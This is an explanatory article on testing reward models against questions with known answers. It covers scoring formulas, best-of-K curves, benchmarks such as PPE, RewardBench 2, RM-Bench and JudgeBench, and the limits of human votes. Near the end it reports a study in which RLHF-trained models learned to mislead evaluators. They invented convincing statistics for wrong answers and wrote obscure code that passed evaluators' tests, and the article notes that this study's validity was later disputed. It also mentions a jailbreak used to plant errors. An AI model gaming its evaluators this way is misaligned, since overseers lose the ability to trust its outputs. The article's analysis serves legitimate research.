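# Judging reward models by questions with known answers

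## What is a reward model, and why is there no answer key for judging one?

A reward model is a program that reads a request and a response to it and returns one number, which should be higher the more people would prefer that response. Developers use this number in place of a human grader when they train a chatbot or choose among its drafts, because no team of people could read everything the chatbot writes during training. Faults in the reward model can pass into the chatbot. These faults are hard to find because, for many everyday requests, there is no answer key to check the scores against.

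MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of responses in which four people judged each pair. In one request, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One response was 356 words long and gave a numbered list of factors, starting with style. The other was 53 words long and said that the choice depends on personal preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, list this pair among those that divided the annotators, and they attribute the disagreement to length. The buyer might be able to say which response was better, though perhaps only after giving the necklace. The annotators knew nothing about the buyer or the recipient.

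By contrast, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test for reward models, includes a geometry question with a known answer: "What kind of triangle has angles of 27, 73 and 80 degrees?" One response calls the triangle acute and scalene. The other three call it obtuse, and two of them give as their reason that 80 is greater than 90. Anyone who knows the definitions can mark these responses, and every competent marker will mark them the same way.

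### From votes to scores

To build a reward model, developers usually start from a language model and replace the part that outputs words with a small layer that outputs a single number. They then collect preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same request and a label showing which one was preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, lists expert raters, other AI systems and automatic checks as further sources of labels, and the choice of source determines which distinctions a reward model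 can learn.

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to one request. The probability that a person chooses A is then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives the long necklace response 1.5 and the short one 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives about a 73% chance that a person picks the long response. A gap of 2 would give 88%, and a gap of zero would give 50%. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that only the gap matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. A score therefore has no meaning by itself. Scores also can't be compared across requests, because training only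 compares responses to the same request.

Training fits the scores to the votes. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked the long response, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator picked the short one, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the program adjusts the reward model to shrink the gap between the two responses' scores.

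Split votes complicate this. If three of four annotators choose the long response and the developer trains on all four votes, the penalty is lowest at a gap of about 1.1, which corresponds to 75%. But developers usually keep only the majority's choice, so the dissenting vote disappears and the penalty keeps falling as the gap widens. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both ways. With both methods, the gaps on pairs that had divided the annotators were much like those on pairs where the annotators agreed, so a wide gap is poor evidence that people agree about a pair.

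### What developers do with the scores

The simpler use is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't change the language model. The language model writes N responses to one request, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.2, 1.5, −0.7 and 0.9, the user sees the one that scored 1.5.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does change the language model, which researchers call the policy in this setting. The policy writes a response to a request, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's internal weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with the next batch of requests. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted from each score a penalty that grew as the policy drifted from its starting point, to guard against exploiting the reward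 model too hard. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the contractors' judgments of good and bad responses reached the policy through the reward model's scores.

For some requests, a developer can use a verifier instead of a reward model. A verifier is a procedure that labels a response right or wrong, for instance by matching its final answer against a reference answer or by running unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the policy on the verifier's labels, where RLHF would use the reward model's scores. Developers with a good verifier have less need for a reward model, so reward models are most needed for requests like the one about the necklace. This makes it somewhat awkward that researchers so often test them on problems like the one about the triangle.

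### Who could supply the labels?

To call a reward model accurate, a tester has to compare its scores with something other than those scores. A low penalty on the training pairs shows only that the model fits the votes it was trained on, however good or bad those votes were. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The tester needs fresh pairs, each with a label from outside the model that marks one response as better.

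Ideally the label would record the asker's intent, meaning what they wanted from the response, all things considered, whether or not they said it. But the tester normally has little more than the words of the request. In another request that divided annotators, the user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a database program. One response gave a short speech in character about being robust and scalable. The other agreed to pretend and printed the server's command prompt. Both responses fit the wording of the request. A user who wanted to practise database queries would have had no use for the speech, but we can't tell from the request whether this user did. Unclear requests like this contributed to roughly a fifth of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined by hand.

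Human votes are the obvious substitute for an answer key, but the InstructGPT project shows their limits. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to train models to act as users intend, so they told contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt had meant and to skip prompts that were too unclear. They acknowledged that a contractor's guess might differ from what the writer had in mind. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their votes also depended on their instructions, which put helpfulness to the user first when they were producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same pair of responses could therefore have received opposite labels at the two stages. Ouyang and colleagues say the resulting model fits the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and themselves.

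Votes on the website Chatbot Arena come closer to what the asker wants, because the asker casts them. Visitors type their own request, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 of these comparisons from 6,120 people. But each vote still records only what the visitor chose on reading the responses. Someone who votes for a fluent explanation without noticing its mistake presumably wanted a correct one.

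A tester can also use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to choose between responses or grade them. Lambert's textbook reproduces an influential prompt whose criteria include helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, with an instruction to disregard length. LLM judges are cheap, but each is another model that somebody would have to check. When Zhang and colleagues ran such a judge on MultiPref, it named a winner about as often in pairs where the annotators disagreed (73.8%) as in pairs where they agreed on a winner (73.1%).

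The triangle is appealing because its label does not depend on whom the tester asks. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also contrasts preference data, on which two reasonable annotators may differ, with the labels in a mathematical dataset. Malik and colleagues cite the subjectivity of preferences as a reason for building their test on right and wrong responses.

### Correct, preferred and intended

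A person who calls one response better than another may mean that it is correct, that people prefer it, or that it is what the asker wanted. These claims are easy to confuse, but different facts make them true. "Acute and scalene" would be the correct description of the triangle even if every annotator voted against it. A preference depends on who read the two responses and what instructions they were given. What the asker wanted depends on the asker, and annotators can misread it even when they all agree.

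Often the three coincide. Most people who ask about the triangle want the right answer and would vote for it if they could recognise it. Frick and colleagues make a similar assumption, that expert humans would always prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. That is reasonable for experts, but the people who vote are not always experts on the question, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

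Even in geometry, two correct responses can suit different people. A pupil with ten more triangles to classify may want a long response that explains the method, while a teacher writing a mark scheme may want only a two-word answer. The verifier will pass both responses, so it can't be used to choose between them.

### Two accuracies and the requests they cover

Researchers have separate measures for correctness and preference. A checkable pair is two responses to the same prompt, one that passes the verifier and one that fails. Correctness accuracy is the share of checkable pairs in which the reward model scores the passing response higher, so random guessing would get about 50%. In tests by Frick and colleagues, the reward model Athene-RM-70B scored 79% on a set of mathematics problems and 59% on a set of science questions.

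Preference accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the reward model gives a higher score to the response people chose. *DualEval* (2026) reports results for two reward models, one proprietary and one public, on pairs with a clear human winner. They matched the human choice on 87.5% and 70.8% of mathematics prompts, a small sample of 120 pairs, and on 74.2% and 59.6% of generic prompts. Accuracy also depends on who voted. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied the training votes 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. Neither kind of accuracy measures how often the reward model gave the higher score to the response the asker wanted.

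Correctness accuracy is also limited to tasks that have a verifier. An open-ended task, such as advice, conversation or fiction, has many acceptable responses and no reference answer. Such requests are common. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer prompts behind InstructGPT, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Those prompts came from users of a developer's tool in the early 2020s, but the general public's requests are fairly similar. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and computer programming for a relatively small share. The same three uses still led in the summer of 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

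These categories measure open-endedness only roughly, since much information-seeking has an answer that people can look up. The recent data also leave out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and probably underrepresent technical use, according to the notes to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). Still, no verifier can check the answers to a large part of what people ask. High accuracy at picking correct responses is informative about that part only if whatever lets a reward model score "acute" above "obtuse" also helps it score the more useful necklace advice above the less useful. What can a developer infer from a reward model's success at picking correct responses about its ability to pick the responses that askers want?

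## How does a question with a known answer become a test of a reward model?

A reward model scores responses but doesn't answer questions itself. To test it with a question whose answer is known, a tester has to collect finished responses, establish which are right, and check whether the reward model scores those higher. The same reward model can look excellent or barely better than chance depending on who wrote the responses and how the tester counts the results.

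Frick and colleagues describe their procedure in enough detail to follow from start to finish. Their test, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains votes from Chatbot Arena and a large collection of responses to problems with known answers.

### From benchmark to checkable pairs

The questions come from five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a way of marking the answers. MMLU-Pro has college-level exam questions with up to ten options each, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options each. MATH has mathematics problems whose answer is a number or an expression. MBPP-Plus has short Python programming tasks. IFEval has requests with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length.

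Frick and colleagues drew up to 500 prompts at random from each benchmark and had a language model answer every prompt 32 times. They did this with four models from 2024: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9b-it, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They settled on 32 as a compromise because it is affordable and, by their account, picking the best of 32 responses shifts a policy's output about as far as RLHF training does. Repeated sampling is only useful if the responses differ, and on MBPP-Plus some models wrote nearly the same program every time. Frick and colleagues therefore told the models to explain each part of the code in comments, which produced more variety.

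A verifier then marks every response. For multiple-choice questions, it searches the text for the chosen letter, and for code, it runs unit tests. MATH answers are harder to check because the same number can be written in different ways, such as 1¾ and 7/4. Frick and colleagues convert answers to symbolic form and use an algebra program to check whether they are equal.

Many prompts can't be used at this point. If a model got a problem right all 32 times, for example, there is no wrong response to compare with. Frick and colleagues drop these prompts, along with most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses passed. With 32 responses, that leaves prompts with between 4 and 28 passes. One reason for the cut-off is that a model can be right by luck. Guessing blindly among ten options gives about three right answers in 32, and a response that reaches the right letter through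 nonsense is a poor example of a good response. The cut-off is less effective for GPQA, where blind guessing gives about eight right answers in 32, enough to keep the prompt. This may partly explain why the reward model Athene-RM-70B did so much worse on those science questions than on MATH.

They take up to 128 of the remaining prompts for each combination of model and benchmark, which gives 2,555 prompts with 81,760 responses. They then draw five checkable pairs at random for each prompt. Because of the filtering, accuracy on these pairs measures how well the reward model judges responses to problems that the policy solves only some of the time. We can infer little from it about responses to problems that the policy always gets right, which may be a large part of what the policy writes.

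### From a verdict to a preference

Knowing whether each response is correct does not by itself establish which one people would prefer, so Frick and colleagues rely on their assumption about what experts prefer. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) defend a more detailed version in *JudgeBench*, a test for LLM judges that also works for reward models. They argue that a judge should check first whether a response follows the request, then whether it is correct, and should consider style only if both responses pass both checks. For example, if someone asks for the capital of Spain, they would rank "Barcelona", which is wrong but tries to answer, above the true but irrelevant reply "1+1=2".

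The assumption is easier to accept for a sum than for a piece of writing. IFEval's verifier would pass a dull essay that reaches the required length and fail a good one that stops ten words short. Malik and colleagues met the same problem when they built the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, and they say it is not clear in advance which of two such responses is better. To keep quality roughly equal, they took all the responses to a given prompt from one language model. They left out constraints that ruin the writing, such as a rule that each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. They also checked by hand that obeying the constraint had not made the response worse.

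Frick and colleagues instead added a sentence before every IFEval prompt saying that it is extremely important to follow all instructions exactly. Few real requests include such a sentence, but with it, a careful reader would agree with the verifier because the asker has said what matters most.

### Counting the results

Suppose a policy answers an algebra problem four times. Two responses pass, and a reward model gives them 2.1 and 1.9. The other two fail and get 0.4 and 3.0. There are four ways to pair a passing response with a failing one. The passing response scores higher in the two pairs with the 0.4 response and lower in the two with the 3.0 response, so correctness accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. Best-of-4 selects the failing response that scored 3.0.

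On a probability problem, the same reward model scores the passing responses 3.1 and 0.2 and the failing ones 1.0 and 0.9. The 3.1 is higher than both failing scores and the 0.2 is lower than both, so pair accuracy is again 50%. This time, though, best-of-4 selects a correct response. Pair accuracy counts every misordered pair equally, while best-of-N depends only on which response scores highest.

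To capture the difference, Frick and colleagues draw a best-of-K curve, where K plays the role of N in best-of-N. For each K from 1 to 32, they take random sets of K responses, select the highest-scoring response in each set, and record how often the selected response passes:

$$B(K) = \mathbb{E}_{S_K}\left[\,g\left(\arg\max_{s \in S_K} r(s)\right)\right]$$

Here S_K is a random set of K responses, r(s) is the reward model's score for response s, and g equals 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails. With only four responses, we can work out the curve by listing every set.

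| Responses to choose from (K) | Algebra problem | Probability problem | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

At K = 1 there is only one response, so every curve starts at the policy's own success rate. Adding responses raises that rate only if the reward model ranks correct ones highest. On the algebra problem the rate falls, because a larger set is more likely to include the wrong response with the inflated score.

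Real curves fall in the same way. Frick and colleagues summarise each curve by its highest point, its value at K = 32 and its average squared distance from a perfect scorer's curve. On responses from Claude 3 Haiku, averaged over the five benchmarks, the reward model InternLM2-7B-Reward peaked at 56.5% and had dropped to 46.2% by K = 32. A developer who used this reward model to choose among 32 responses would have got worse answers than one who stopped at the peak. A rising curve can also flatten. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, tested a reward model that produces a spread of possible scores for each response, and ranked responses by the average. On PPE, its selections were right 51.2% of the time with two candidates, 56.2% with eight and 57.6% with 32. Going from 16 candidates to 32 added only about a quarter of a percentage point.

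A bad scorer can look good when it is judged by the highest point of its curve. The curve includes K = 1, so its peak can hardly fall below the policy's own success rate. Frick and colleagues include a baseline that scores longer responses higher. It preferred the passing program in only 31% of MBPP-Plus pairs, yet its best-of-K result there is 57%, which is probably the rate at which the policies wrote working code.

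PPE has one more metric, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which treats the reward model as a classifier of right and wrong responses. The classifier accepts every response that scores above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off accepts more of the right responses, but usually more of the wrong ones too. The ROC curve plots the share of right responses accepted against the share of wrong responses accepted as the cut-off moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right response outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

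For a single prompt, AUC is the accuracy over all possible pairs, which is 50% for both the algebra problem and the probability problem. But scores are not comparable across prompts, so Frick and colleagues first rescale each prompt's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. This rescaling doesn't change the AUC for a single prompt, so they presumably pool the responses from different prompts before drawing the curve. After rescaling, the passing algebra responses score 0.65 and 0.58, and the failing probability responses score 0.28 and 0.24. Comparing all four passing responses with all four failing ones gives an AUC of 62.5%, although the reward model orders the responses to each problem no better than before.

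AUC is still useful for comparing policies. For Athene-RM-70B it averaged 0.71 on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.65 on responses from GPT-4o mini. These figures fit Frick and colleagues' expectation that a stronger policy's mistakes would be harder to recognise.

None of these numbers is right for every purpose. Someone who shows users the best of 32 drafts should look at the curve at K = 32. The choice is less obvious for training. Frick and colleagues trained policies with nine reward models to see which number best predicts the outcome.

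### Where the wrong answers come from

In PPE, every wrong response comes from a language model's failed attempt to answer the question correctly. Other tests contain mistakes that someone asked for, or pair a right answer from one author with a wrong answer from another. In those tests, a reward model may be able to tell the right answer from the wrong one without detecting the mistake.

The maths part of the first RewardBench, a widely used test from 2024, had this weakness. It pairs a correct solution written by a person with one written by GPT-4 that contains natural mistakes. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, reports accuracies above 95% on these pairs and repeats a likely explanation. Solutions by people are usually shorter and less detailed than those by machines, so a reward model could get nearly full marks by recognising the human one, without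 checking the mathematics. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* makes this criticism and offers RewardMATH as a replacement. RewardMATH uses the same kind of problem but has GPT-4 rewrite the correct solution. The reward model has to rank this version above all nine incorrect solutions, which also come from language models. According to *AceMath*, most reward models did this about 30% of the time or less.

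Part of the fall from 95% to 30% comes from the switch from pairs to lists of ten, where guessing gets 10% instead of 50%. A reward model that scored the correct solution above each of the nine wrong ones seven times in eight, independently, would rank it first only about 30% of the time. The nine comparisons aren't independent, since they share one correct solution, so the typical accuracy against a single wrong solution was probably lower than seven in eight, though still well above 30%. Removing the style cue also lowered the scores, and we can't tell from the two figures how much each change contributed.

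Tan and colleagues avoid differences in authorship by taking both responses from the same model. They have GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and keep the questions it got right only some of the time. They reason that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The resulting benchmark, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs, with 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Some responses had failed the automatic check only because of their formatting, which would have given judges a shortcut. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-4o mini, extract and mark each answer again, and removed the responses for which the two results differed. They acknowledge that, because of this design, the pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o itself.

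JudgeBench also scores LLM judges more strictly, because they tend to favour a response for its position in the pair. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and the pair counts as wrong if the two verdicts contradict each other. A judge that always chose the first response would score zero, and one that guessed at random would score about 25%. A reward model scores each response separately, so order doesn't matter and random guessing still gets 50%.

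In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) vary style on purpose. For mathematics and programming, they use much the same method as Tan and colleagues. GPT-4o answers each problem several times, and answer keys or unit tests identify one right and one wrong response. General chat has no such check, so they use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training, to make GPT-4o insert a factual mistake into a good response. Human annotators confirm that the mistake is there. In one example, the mistake is a single word. The altered response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement instead of quantum superposition.

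Each response then gets two further versions. GPT-4o removes the Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to make a plain version, then summarises that to make a short one. With three versions of the right response and three of the wrong one, every prompt yields nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues call a comparison normal if both responses have the same style, hard if the wrong response has the more elaborate style, and easy if the right response does. Each group has three comparisons, so the overall score is the plain average of the three groups' scores. The highest-ranked reward model in 2024 scored 70.1% overall and 46.6% on the hard comparisons. There is a small risk that a summary might leave out the step that made a solution wrong, although Liu and colleagues say that annotators verified correctness in every subject.

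Malik and colleagues tested two of these precautions on the factual questions in RewardBench 2. They built some sets of responses from natural mistakes and others from mistakes they had told a model to make. Reward models found the natural mistakes hardest, which suggests that they can detect traces of planting in the others. Taking all the responses from one model did not clearly change the difficulty, and scores from the different ways of combining responses correlated above 0.85. These comparisons covered only factual questions, however, and the first RewardBench had a more extreme mismatch, between responses written by a person and responses written by a machine.

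Even when the wrong answers are natural mistakes by a single model, a superficial feature such as length can help identify the right one. The baseline that favoured longer responses was right in 31% of PPE's MBPP-Plus pairs, so a rule that favoured shorter programs would have been right in about 69%, assuming few ties. Athene-RM-70B did about as well, at 68%, and only one reward model in the original results did clearly better, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B at 74%. On the other four benchmarks, the baseline scored between 48% and 52%, so length was almost no help. A tester who avoids planted errors therefore still needs to run simple baselines like this one, separately for each subject.

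| Test | Responses compared | Origin of the wrong responses | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, maths part | 1 right, 1 wrong | Natural, but by a different author from the right one | 50% |
| RewardMATH | 1 right, 9 wrong | Natural, from several models | 10% |
| JudgeBench | 1 right, 1 wrong | Natural, from GPT-4o | 50% for reward models |
| RM-Bench | 1 right, 1 wrong, in three styles each | Natural in maths and code, planted in chat | 50% |
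| PPE | Pairs, or up to 32 at once | Natural, from the same model as the right ones | 50% on pairs |
| RewardBench 2, most subjects | 1 right, 3 wrong | Natural in maths and instruction-following, mixed in factual questions | 25% |

### How much of the label does a program supply?

PPE starts from benchmarks that already have answer keys. Malik and colleagues wanted prompts that nobody had used in a test before, so about 70% of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are unpublished requests that people had typed to a chatbot. Such requests don't come with answers, so the researchers had to establish right and wrong themselves, using a different method for each of the test's six subjects.

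In the part on precise instructions, which has 160 prompts, a program checks whether each response follows the instruction. For example, one user asked for the root meaning of the word "politics", and Malik and colleagues added the constraint that every sentence should end with an emoji. A short function can check that in any response and will return the same result every time.

For the 183 maths prompts, Malik and colleagues sampled five responses from each of eight models, several of them specialised in mathematics, and treated the most common final answer as the key. Exact matching failed too often because people's own questions lead to answers with different units, rounding or a sentence of explanation. They then used a small language model to decide which responses agreed with the key, but it made mistakes too, so they checked every example by hand. The label on the triangle question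 therefore comes from the models' most common answer and a human check. This is as good as a proof for a triangle, but for a university-level chemistry problem it depends on how carefully the person checked.

For factual questions, LLMs rather than a program judge the responses. One prompt asks about the differences between Test and one-day cricket, and one of the wrong responses invents a scoring bonus for sixes. GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate, and Malik and colleagues assembled sets of one accurate and three inaccurate responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set. They discarded the sets where the two models disagreed, around 30% of the total, and spot-checked the rest. Agreement between two LLM judges is useful evidence, but it can't reveal an error that both make. If both models were wrong about a rule of cricket, the test would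 treat the error as fact, and a reward model would lose a point for preferring the correct response.

In the safety part, the label also reflects a decision about how a chatbot ought to behave. In one example, a user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the response marked as right is a refusal. Malik and colleagues used written rubrics, GPT-4o and a manual check of every example, and left out categories where they expected reasonable people to disagree. Some readers will still think an adult with a hobby should get an answer, and no fact about tattoo guns settles this the way the angles settle the question about the triangle.

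The Focus part labels responses by how they were produced, without checking them individually. To make wrong responses, Malik and colleagues had a model rewrite the user's prompt slightly and answer the new version. If a user asked for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the wrong response might be an essay on its environmental effects. The last part, Ties, covers questions with several equally good answers.

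The overall score on RewardBench 2 is the unweighted average of the scores on its six parts. Only one part relies on programs alone to decide which answers are right. When someone describes a test like this as "verifiable", it helps to check how the answers in each part were verified.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Many reward models came close to full marks on the first RewardBench, but *reWordBench* (2025) argues that part of the improvement on standard tests may be overfitting. It found that strong reward models lost substantial accuracy when inputs were reworded in ways that should not have affected the ranking. Malik and colleagues report that leading models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor. Part of that gap is due to RewardBench 2's one-of-four scoring.

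In September 2026 Wang and colleagues published a comparison that covers four of the tests. They took many of the older results from a 2025 paper. The table shows their own reward model, one from 2024 and one from 2025, together with GPT-4o as an LLM judge.

| Test | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (2024) | GPT-4o (2024) | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | DRM-Multi-8B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
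| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 64.9 | 78.2 | 65.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 60.7 | 67.1 | 75.1 | 63.8 |
| RM-Bench | 64.7 | 73.1 | 82.6 | 68.8 |
| JudgeBench | 62.9 | 59.8 | 73.4 | 58.6 |

The 2025 Skywork model has the highest score in the comparison on all four tests. The newest model, DRM-Multi-8B, scores well below it, but Wang and colleagues were mainly comparing ways of producing a score and kept the underlying language model and training data the same as in an older design. The comparison includes no frontier models from 2026, and its only closed models are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so higher scores are probably possible now. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored 89.8% as an LLM judge on the maths part of RewardBench 2, while the best trained reward model in the same results scored 77.6%.

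Small differences between scores from different publications mean little. Liu and colleagues gave the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 67.0% on RM-Bench, while the 2026 comparison gave it 71.7%. Percentages from different tests also aren't directly comparable. A reward model that picks the right response out of four 78% of the time must beat each wrong response, on average, at least 78% of the time and perhaps as much as 92%. So 78% on RewardBench 2, which uses four responses, could be a better performance than 83% on RM-Bench, which uses pairs.

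The overall averages also hide large gaps between subjects. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score on RewardBench 2 in Malik and colleagues' own results, at 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on Focus, where the wrong responses answer a different question, and 66.3% on precise instructions, where the wrong responses are genuine attempts that failed a program's check.

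## Why trust an answer key over human votes?

Human votes on pairs of responses are more direct evidence of what people prefer than an answer key is, so using a key needs a defence. The usual one is that people who ask a question with a right answer generally want that answer. When the question is hard, many of them can't tell which response is right, and they choose the one that is longer, better formatted or more confident. Those qualities don't affect a verifier's label, so on hard questions with right answers, the label should be closer than the vote to what people want.

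Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on this reasoning. They accept that crowds can judge simple questions, but doubt that people without specialist knowledge can check a complicated proof under time pressure. Some steps of this argument have stronger evidence than others.

### Do people want the correct answer?

A vote for a wrong answer is ambiguous because the voter may have missed the mistake or noticed it and not minded. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected two sets of judgments on 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained, and a different group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The raters may not have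 cared much about accuracy, or they may have missed the errors, since few people check the facts in a product description.

People seem to judge differently when they want a fact. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on responses from chatbots that search the web. Longer responses tended to win, but the link between length and winning was less than half as strong when the user wanted to look up a fact. The researchers also entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Chatbot Arena with and without web search, and switched off its citations. Voters had no clear favourite overall, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the version without, and 245 ties. But on factual lookups they preferred the version with search, which the researchers attribute to its precise figures, dates and names. Voters may have rewarded these details without checking them,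 but someone who wants a right answer would at least look for such precision.

The claim that people want the correct answer best fits factual lookups, which made up only 19.3% of the requests in Search Arena. It applies partly to requests for analysis or recommendations, which depend on facts but rarely have a single right answer.

### Can voters recognise it?

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) showed 301 people in the United States questions with a language model's answers and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Among the 122 who saw the models' ordinary explanations, the area under the ROC curve was about 0.59 to 0.60, so a typical participant trusted a right answer more than a wrong one only about six times in ten. The models' internal probabilities did much better, at 0.75 to 0.78.

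On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, and they saw one answer at a time. A voter who sees two responses side by side can also check whether they contradict each other, which would show that at least one is wrong.

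Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people better conditions. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged answers to questions about a long passage. They could consult the passage, had three minutes per answer, and received double pay for a correct verdict, so indifference can't easily explain their mistakes. Ten students with Python experience judged solutions to programming problems. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. People also wrote the answer keys, but without a time limit.

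The evaluators judged responses from each language model before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. Training raised their approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the share of correct responses barely changed. The table shows how often they approved responses to questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong responses approved before RLHF | Wrong responses approved after RLHF |
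|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions | Reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passage questions | Reward model fitted to judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing two simple unit tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, including statistics. They also wrote programs that were harder to read. In one case, a program passed all the tests a student wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

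The figures from after training are in doubt. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the project's code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no passage at all. Training could therefore teach a policy to sound right but could hardly teach it to answer correctly. After the three researchers supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, training against a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of its problem descriptions were also cut short.

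Even before RLHF, people with the passage in front of them approved more than 40% of wrong answers, and programmers approved almost 30% of wrong programs. These rates are high for motivated people who had minutes to spend on each response.

Ordinary requests are easier to judge. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the voting site, reports that experts who fact-checked pairs of responses with a search engine agreed with visitors' votes 72% to 83% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other 79% of the time in one set of comparisons and 90% in the other. The paper attributes the gap of roughly 5 to 10 points mostly to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. One response in each pair came from GPT-4 Turbo and the other from a weaker model, so the better response may often have been obvious. Miroyan and colleagues found lower agreement, 68%, when three experts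 judged 100 pairs from Search Arena. Votes on everyday requests are therefore far from random, and the case for an answer key depends on the hard questions.

Unreliable human votes are hard to identify, so a tester can't easily filter them out. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims with the help of retrieved text or a model's explanation. Their confidence averaged more than 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. The time they took had almost no correlation with their accuracy, perhaps because harder claims take longer.

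### What do votes follow instead?

The best evidence comes from experiments that deliberately change the style of a response. Steyvers and colleagues gave participants different explanations for the same answers. Some were long (a median of 115 words in the GPT-3.5 version), some were short (a median of 34), and others stated only how sure the model was. Participants trusted an answer more when the explanation was longer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence. Participants also trusted answers that began "I am sure" more than those that began "I am not sure".

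Hosking and colleagues ran a similar test of tone. They told language models to respond either authoritatively or cautiously, then compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful marks on a sample of 300 responses. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in the authoritative responses. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious responses than in the models' normal ones, while the crowdworkers thought the cautious responses contained more.

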